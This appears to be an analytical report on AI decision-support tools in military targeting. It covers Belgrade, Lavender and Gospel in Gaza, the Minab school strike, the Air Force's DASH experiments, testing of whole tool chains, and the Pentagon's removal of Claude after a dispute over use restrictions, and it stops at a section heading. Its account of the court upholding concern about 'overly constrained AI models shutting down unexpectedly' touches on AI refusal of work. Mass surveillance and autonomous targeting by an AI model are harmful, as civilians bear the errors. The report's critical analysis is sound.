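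The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but no one asked how the officer had found the building. The package therefore left the agency with no warning about the building's location, the equivalent of losing the confidence score at the interface. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff took the missing warning to mean that the location was reliable.

The reviewers checked the coordinates against a database entry that a mapping analyst had made for the same target, so the two inevitably matched. Tenet called this a "circular process". Other staff searched for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby and found none, because every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. Tenet explained that officials built the databases "to catalog targets not non-targets", so keeping embassy addresses current had low priority.

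US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the correct location in the databases. The only independent check came from an intelligence officer who came across the proposed target by chance and remembered that the supply agency was a block away. The process did not provide for such a check. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found supporting evidence that evening, but left for training before he could pass it on. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft were already on their way, and the people he reached thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target, though perhaps not the headquarters.

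Tenet was defending his own agency, and The New York Times reported at the time that many Chinese officials doubted the bombing was an accident. His account of how it happened is still credible, because it assigns much of the blame to the CIA and describes the failures in detail.

### Israel's tools in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has reportedly used separate tools for buildings, people and locations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list two of them, the Gospel and Lavender, among early military AI decision support systems. In November 2023, the Israeli army publicly described the Gospel as a system that quickly produces target recommendations for analysts to compare with their own findings. According to the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, it mainly recommends buildings as targets.

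The public knows about the other two largely from an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in the same magazines in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told Abraham that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000. A tool called Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name.

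The officers also said that a check of several hundred names found about 90 percent of them correct. This figure is the share of marked people who belonged on the list, so it can't fall to 15 percent as the truck detector's figure did. If about 90 percent of the whole list was correct, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Abraham's account also suggests how an error could pass from one tool to the next. People in Gaza often changed phones or gave them away, and one officer said this caused many of Lavender's mistakes. If the location tool followed the same phone, it would correctly report that the phone was at home, but the report would not show that the phone had a new owner. Officers also said that hours could pass between an alert and a strike, and that the person had sometimes left while the family was still there.

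The army denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. Part of this disagreement is about wording, since software that cross-references phone and location records can also produce a ranking. The disagreement about how officers used the results is more serious. The accounts of six people with first-hand knowledge are substantial evidence, but without the army's records, outsiders can't measure the error rate or trace a particular strike through the tools.

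### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, which draws on the research group's list of victims' names and ages. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

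The building had once been part of an Iranian base next door. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) it had found that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two people told Reuters (2026) that outdated data may have been the cause. Both outlets' sources may have been describing the same inquiry, so the Reuters report is weaker support than a separate investigation would be.

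Satellite pictures showed the change years before the strike. A Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates new, separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But others missed the note, partly because the systems involved didn't exchange data.

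Senior commanders also received messages warning that the intelligence behind the whole target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN reporting cited in Reed's (2026) *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. Two sources told CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the commanders approved the strikes anyway for "expediency". The warning about the whole list therefore reached people who could have acted on it, even though the note about this building was lost between systems.

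The evidence about AI is much thinner. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk that Maven proposed ways to strike targets in Iran. The Decoder writes that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither statement shows that an AI tool chose or ranked the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base had probably been on a human-made target list for years. They also described a further review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when people can ask for a check for changes using image-comparison software. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this check for Minab.

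Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, but that depends on what data the AI had. Software that compared new pictures with old ones, or searched the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school, might well have caught it. A language model that summarised the existing target record would have repeated it. The reporting therefore points to a data failure and a human decision to go ahead, but it doesn't show whether AI tools passed the error on, missed a chance to catch it or added to the pressure to approve targets quickly.

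The official report might answer this, but the Pentagon has been slow to release it. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the findings would not be released until after the November elections at the earliest.

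Meanwhile, the people still planning strikes had limited access to the lessons. By early July the Pentagon hadn't ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews. The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Such an investigation may establish fault fairly, but it is a poor way to correct a database that other planners are using. An error in one building's record suggests similar errors in records of the same age.

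### When more tools and better connections help

Joining tools together can spread mistakes, but it might also help people catch them. In Belgrade and Minab, the correct information existed, and a better connection might have delivered it in time. A system that attached the 2019 note to the building's record, and showed it to everyone who opened that record, would have given several people a chance to stop.

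Direct connections also remove copying mistakes. Suppose staff retype a report with ten fields three times on its way through a headquarters, and get one field in 200 wrong each time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 percent. A tested interface copies the fields correctly every time, unless someone has set it up wrongly, in which case it makes the same mistake in every report.

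Varied tools can be even more valuable for protecting sites that a force must not hit. Suppose three checks each recognise 80 percent of schools, and a flag from any one of them stops the process until a person has reviewed the site again. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8 percent of schools (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same schools because they use the same database, the figure is 20 percent. Adding checks also adds work. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of other sites, about 14 percent of those sites will need another review, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to overrule the flags.

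There is little field evidence that AI has reduced mistakes of this kind. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and finds that civilian harm rose after the US introduced AI, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise, and those tools were far weaker than today's. The arithmetic shows what independent checks could achieve, but nobody has yet published a comparable measurement from a war.

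A check is most independent when it uses a different kind of information from the original tool, such as a radar image instead of a photograph, a recent picture instead of an old one, or a public business directory instead of a military database. Changing the supplier but keeping the same inputs adds much less independence. For any confirmed target or report, a reviewer can therefore ask what information the confirming tool used that the original tool did not. In Belgrade, the confirmation added no new information because it relied on the same coordinates, copied into another file.

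## Testing one tool and testing the whole chain

A force can look for errors like these before anyone relies on a tool. Much of the public evidence on single planning tools comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since April 2025.

### One function at a time

DASH uses the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a map of command and control that the Air Force began developing in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model splits command and control into 52 functions. Each function is a decision, listed with the information needed to make it. Thirteen belong to battle management, which means directing forces during an operation, and each of the 13 feeds into the next.

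The Air Force has experimented with three of them. "Perceive actionable entity" determines which actions towards an object are possible, permissible and desirable, from striking it to rescuing or resupplying it. "Match effectors" picks the best available system for the action. "Generate battle courses of action" adds the support the action needs, such as refuelling, and works out routes and timing.

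In each of the first three rounds, the Air Force asked companies for software that performed one function. It explained the requirements and expected outputs and left the design to the companies, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. Coders from the Air Force's test unit also took part. The site was unclassified, so companies didn't have to wait months for security approval.

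| Round | Function | Software teams | Operators | Build time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | 4 companies, 1 military | US and Canadian | About a week of coding | Decisions seven times faster, errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match effectors | 6 companies, 1 military | US | Two weeks | Answers in under 10 seconds, 30 times more options, accuracy on par with people's |
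| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | 6 companies, 1 military | US, Canadian and British | Not given | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three, joined together | 6 companies, 1 military | US Air Force and Space Force | Two-week event | Faster decisions, no overall figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and courses of action | Not given | US Air Force and Space Force | Two-week event | No figures |

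Most of these results come from news articles by the public affairs office of an Air Force wing that helps run the experiments. The Air Force has apparently published no technical report giving the number of plans, the spread of scores or the scoring rules.

### The first three rounds

In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with prototype software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). They decided about seven times faster with the prototypes, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the run with their usual tools came first. A new scenario stops people from remembering the answers, but they still get used to the kind of problem. If half the crews had started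 with the prototypes, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than anyone could read, so the quality of the few at the top of the list matters more than the total. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. If only 70 percent of 300 solutions are valid, 90 solutions are invalid, and the commander needs to know which ones.

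Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more cautious. The tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described subtle errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering the cloudy weather. He said two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks.

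Breaking Defense calculated that the tools wrote plans about 400 times faster than people, but this counts plans that nobody has checked. Suppose that checking a plan takes two minutes, whoever wrote it. People then need 22 minutes to produce three checked plans, and a planner with the software needs about six, so the software still makes the work three and a half times faster. If the planner checks all ten of the software's plans, the work takes 20 minutes, almost as long as people need to produce three.

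In DASH 3, people typically took 19 minutes, and the judges considered 48 percent of their plans viable and tactically valid, against 97 percent for the best tool. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the director of the experiments, as saying that the tools took less than a minute and were up to 90 percent faster. Cutting 19 minutes to less than one would save at least 94 percent of the time, so the figures may come from different comparisons.

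### How far to trust the 97 percent

The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent is the score of people in general. When testers pick the best of several tools by their test scores, the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is, an effect called the optimiser's curse. If seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 80 percent of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each, the top score will be about 89 percent on average through luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the winner on one set of problems and reporting its score on another. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in DASH 3, but without the other tools' scores, a buyer can't tell what a typical supplier would deliver.

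Ohlund told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, that the experiments were meant to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools and how good they were. The best score is enough to answer the second question, because a single excellent tool shows that a company can build one.

The problems were also hard for the people in ways that did not affect the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone" and put them under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). Most knew air operations but had to plan for space, cyber and naval problems too. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the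 data they normally work with.

People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of background documents. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered them. The company with the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute doesn't appear to include this preparation, and in a war somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed. A fairer comparison would give people a searchable copy of the same cleaned data, because part of the machine's advantage may have come from having better-prepared information.

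Scoring is another weak point. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. A neatly formatted plan can look more valid than one a tired crew wrote in a hurry.

The simulation couldn't fully include weather either. Staff announced weather events, such as a closed airfield, by hand, so the 97 percent doesn't show that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake General Claude described. The published accounts also don't mention an enemy who reacted to the plans. Ohlund said in 2026 that newer experiments were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios".

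DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat hurried people at unfamiliar problems, a situation crews may well face in a real war. It gives little reason to think the tool would beat an experienced staff at its usual work. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Joining tools from different companies

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions for the first time, in a two-week round called MASH, short for Multi-DASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation ran three tools from different teams. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built an "orchestrator", software that passes data and definitions between the tools. Operators saw the same kind of screen whichever company's tool was running.

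One of them, Captain Adam Sochia, said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* also describes operators giving feedback to developers who sat directly behind them and changed the software quickly. That is a good way to improve a tool, but the same operators then judged the result, and another crew might like it less. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data was still being analyzed. MASH shows that tools from different companies can exchange data in a prepared setting, but nobody has yet published a measure of how good the resulting plans were.

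The July 2026 round used harder scenarios, in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that laboratory software measured each run with and without the companies' tools and showed the results immediately, but she does not include them. Developers who see their scores after every run can tune a tool to the test, so a final evaluation needs scenarios they have never seen.

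### Why good parts can make a bad chain

Testers usually give a tool clean inputs when they test it alone. In a chain, the tool gets whatever the previous one produced. The planning function in MASH takes the matching tool's choice as given and adds support to it. Suppose a force has to evacuate wounded soldiers, and the matching tool picks an aircraft that can't land in the fog at the nearest airfield. The planning tool then adds fuel, an escort and a route, all correct for that aircraft. A judge who scores only the planning tool will call the plan valid, even though it fails to evacuate the soldiers.

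One tool can also give the next more options than it can process quickly. If a matching tool offers 300 options and a planning tool spends 30 seconds on each in turn, the planning takes two and a half hours. The designers could pass on only the top three, but then a good option ranked fourth would be lost, and testers need to check how often that happens.

Two planning tools may each produce a sound plan and still assign the same tanker aircraft to different missions, because both read a list that showed it as free. Testing either tool alone can't reveal the conflict. A person who can carefully check one tool's output may not be able to do the same when three tools produce output at once. Even without such problems, small error rates add up over several steps.

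Testing the whole chain is harder when buyers can mix suppliers. If seven teams each supplied one tool for each of the three functions, a buyer could assemble 7 × 7 × 7, or 343, different chains. Testing the 21 tools one by one wouldn't show which of those chains work well.

### Designing an end-to-end test

An end-to-end test covers the whole chain, including the people, from the first input to the final decision. Testers need fixed scenarios in which they know the true situation, and they should hide some of these from the suppliers. To compare the new chain with the old process, crews of similar experience should use both, with half starting on each. Some crews should run each scenario with the old process and others with the new chain, so that neither gets the easier scenarios.

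| Condition | Example | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Complete and correct data | Time, staff hours and quality of the decision |
| Injected fault | An outdated building record, or local time labelled as universal time | Which step caught it, how long this took and whether it changed the decision |
| Lost link | The feed of supply data stops for 30 minutes | When staff noticed, and whether all copies agreed after it returned |
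| Conflicting outputs | Two tools put the same convoy in different places | Whether the display showed the conflict and how staff resolved it |
| Changed priority | The commander reverses an instruction halfway through | Which tools kept working to the old instruction |
| Overload | Ten times the usual number of reports | What staff stopped checking |

Time is easy to measure, so it tends to dominate the results. To measure quality, several judges should agree on their criteria before the test and score decisions presented in a common format, without knowing which process produced them. They should ask whether a plan is feasible and lawful, whether it does what the commander wanted, and whether the staff knew about the important doubts. Sometimes the right decision is to wait for another report, which would count as a failure in a test that counts only finished plans. In some scenarios, an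 experienced officer should also play the enemy and adapt to what the staff does.

Testers can't cover everything. For many AI systems, comprehensive testing has become difficult, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges. A clean record also proves less than it seems to. If a chain has a chance *p* of a serious failure in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

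(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure, more than most exercises with live crews can provide.

Simulation can supply many of the extra runs. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), recommends simulation, provided that testers keep comparing the results with physical tests. DOT&E also recommends choosing combinations of conditions by statistical design. Five conditions that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 can still show the effect of every condition and every pair, as long as interactions among three or more conditions make little difference. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only measure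 of workload and frustration.

DOT&E is also supporting work on a test network that connects representative command systems, sensors and weapons across the services, with any mix of live, recorded and simulated parts. Such a network would make end-to-end tests much cheaper to repeat, because testers wouldn't have to assemble every real system each time.

### What to repeat after an update

A test result applies to one version of the chain. After a supplier updates a component, testers should repeat:

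- the component's own tests, including every serious mistake it has made before
- checks on its connections, such as formats, units, empty fields and the meaning of its confidence scores
- tests of every later step that uses its output, directly or indirectly
- a few end-to-end scenarios with staff
- the security scan

An average score can hide what an update changed. Suppose the old version of a tool got 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one got 920. The new version may have fixed 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones, and those 40 may be cases that staff have learned not to worry about. Testers therefore need to compare the versions case by case.

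Even an update that makes no new mistakes can disrupt later steps. If the old version scored 200 vehicles above the confidence cutoff and the new version scores 300, analysts have 50% more vehicles to check. Steps before the updated tool usually don't need retesting unless results flow back to them, as when an assessment tool's output determines where drones should look next.

A new language model, a changed data model or a new division of work between people and software requires the full end-to-end test. If two tools share a language model, changing it means retesting both.

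Frequent updates make it difficult to test the whole chain. If six components each change once a month, the chain changes about every five days, which is also how often the XVIII Airborne Corps reported updates. No force can run a full exercise that often. A force can test each updated component and its connections automatically, run a few staff scenarios each week and run the full test for major changes. It should also repeat the full test at fixed intervals, because many small updates can add up to a large change. The Pentagon wants to use new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for any of this testing.

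Quick updates can still be worth having. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* gives the example of the Navy updating the software of its Aegis combat system at sea in 2024. GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy require repeated rounds of testing that use regular input from users and "digital twins", which are detailed computer copies of a system. These were among 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

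### The Pentagon's test office

Little has been published about how the AI chains now in use perform in tests. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025 has no entry for Maven or NGC2 among its department-wide and Army programmes, though it has one for the Command Post Computing Environment, the older Army system whose tasks Maven is meant to automate. The fiscal year ended before Maven was due to become a programme of record, and the services also run their own tests, some of them secret, so outsiders can't tell how much testing took place.

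DOT&E also has far fewer staff than before. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he expected to save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45.

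GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, in some cases on programmes outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office lost a directorate covering networked command systems and another covering emerging technologies, the areas closest to AI decision support. Cyber assessment did better, falling from ten posts to five and then recovering to nine, according to GAO.

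The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 active programmes lost their independent tester. More worryingly, Military Times reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's main routes for fielding new equipment quickly. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some required tests.

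GAO's staffing figures are reliable. The warning that faulty systems may reach troops comes from the testing office's remaining staff, who know the work but also have an interest in getting their colleagues back. GAO reported a higher risk but didn't identify any system that had reached troops with a fault testers missed.

The testing rules are also changing. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024 reported that the office had settled all comments on new manuals for testing software and AI-enabled systems. In its next annual report, the office promised to overhaul test policy and manuals again to match Hegseth's faster buying system.

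### The Army's security assessment of NGC2

The Army's assessment of the Next Generation Command and Control prototype is a rare public look at a whole system. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, who was responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies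 in early NGC2 prototype*.

Palantir replied that the assessment had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. That can be true even if Chiulli was right about the whole system, because a secure platform can still run insecure applications, and users can still be given access to data they shouldn't see. Artillery crews used the prototype successfully in live firing that September, which showed that it could send fire missions quickly, but not whether an intruder could have read them.

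Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the process for finding and fixing weaknesses. He said the Army had worked with the system's developer to triage and mitigate them, according to Collins (2025). An assessment is meant to find such problems in a prototype, so the memo counts partly in the Army's favour.

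By the summer of 2026, officials said every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the applications came from over 60 vendors, and that the Army had excluded companies that couldn't meet its security requirements. Teams keep scanning the software while in use, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside the trials. These steps address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. The officials gave less detail about who can see which data and what the system logs, and their account doesn't replace a published reassessment.

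In one test, monitoring software detected an application behaving strangely and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Quarantine protects the rest of the system, but any tool that depends on the missing application loses its input. An end-to-end test should therefore include a quarantine at a time when staff need the application.

The July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin came closer to a full test of the chain than the DASH rounds, because thousands of soldiers used the system in the field. DefenseScoop (2026), whose reporters watched for four days, found that troops generally valued the live tracking of positions and some of the AI applications. But soldiers were trying out more than 90 technologies at once, which makes it hard to credit any result to one of them. Some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 when connections failed, according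 to Axios, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Measuring how well those soldiers did with whiteboards would have given the Army a useful comparison.

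## Replacing a supplier while the system is in use

When a supplier updates its own model, the people who built the old version can help users adjust to the new one. A force that changes supplier loses that help, and it may have to make the change during operations. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's language model, Claude, while US forces were using it in a war.

### Where Claude sat in Maven

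Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects language models to Maven's data. When a user asks a question, such a layer typically finds the relevant records, adds instructions and sends them to the model with the question. The model returns text, which the layer shows to the user or passes to another function. Maven's image recognition models are separate, so they could keep working without Claude.

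In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent. It sat "on top" of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

Other work had come to depend on Claude. Palantir's software layer lets staff build their own assistants and functions around a language model, and CSIS describes a Maven feature that uses one to help staff with the rules on sharing intelligence with partner countries. The people who built these functions probably adjusted their instructions until Claude gave good answers, and another model may respond to the same instructions differently.

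Palantir says its software is model-agnostic, meaning it can work with models from many companies, and its commercial customers can pick one from a catalogue. Maven's users didn't have that choice because Maven runs on classified networks. Most companies run their models in ordinary commercial data centres, and users can't send secret questions there from a classified network. So a supplier has to install a copy of its model on approved computers inside the network, get it through a security review and bring in each update the same way.

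Anthropic was the first leading AI company to do this, after Palantir announced a partnership with it in November 2024. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily start using other models. Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

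The Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in a July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon accepted terms of service that restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each target. When the two sides renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to remove these restrictions and allow "any lawful use".

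The Pentagon's view is that military commanders decide, within the law, how forces use their tools, and that a supplier that sets its own limits is inserting itself into the chain of command. Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains that a promise to obey the law didn't settle the objection to surveillance because surveillance law doesn't account for AI, which can combine social media posts, gun permits and other records that the Pentagon may already collect.

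Both sides had real concerns. A commander can't plan around a tool if its supplier may object halfway through an operation. But when a contract includes restrictions, the buyer knows in advance what the tool is not for, and the Pentagon had signed a contract with these restrictions seven months earlier.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order came about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for the company to back down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), and wrote that troops would never be "held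 hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

The Pentagon said on 5 March that it had formally notified Anthropic of its designation as a supply chain risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, promised to challenge the decision in court but offered to help with a smooth transition (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

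Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | Under a defence procurement law | Under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: judges refuse to block the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes it down | 25 September: judges uphold it by 2 to 1 |

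Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

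The Washington judges had signalled a different view in April. MeriTalk quotes them as weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September, the majority called the designation reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

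The two courts therefore disagree about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its opinions. The designation under the 2018 law stands, so contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court. Winning that review wouldn't put Claude back in Maven, because the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, as Anthropic's own lawyer had pointed out.

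### When Claude left Maven

At first, officials had little idea how quickly they could replace the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

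The six months ended on 27 August. Two weeks later, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Stanley and Michael were both right, Maven changed models between late April and July.

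Several of the BBC's sources, however, said the military was still using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a summary of the BBC's report by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Pentagon officials then confirmed that they had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after the order.

Both accounts may be true. According to 吳, the BBC's sources said Claude was in the military's main intelligence and data systems but didn't name Maven. They may have been describing part of the 10 percent that Michael said was still to move. "Transitioned" could also mean that Maven used a new model by default while some older functions still called Claude. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as quick and easy, while the BBC's sources are anonymous. The Pentagon hasn't released a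 log showing which model answered each request, which would settle the matter.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the switch hadn't hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes that Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the US military. But a former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration is painful.

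### What users said about the new models

The main public report on what Maven's users think of the models comes from Michael. He said those who had seen newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He gave no numbers and didn't say how many users he meant. They may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to keep updating a model it was removing.

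Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, which could not read an inbox and did not let this user build agents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. Vincent describes GenAI.mil as an unclassified tool, so the complaint doesn't apply directly to Maven.

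The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test comparing Claude with its replacements. In a useful test, each model would answer the same few hundred real questions, and analysts would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would count the missing and invented facts in each answer and record how many minutes they needed to correct it.

### The steps of a sound replacement

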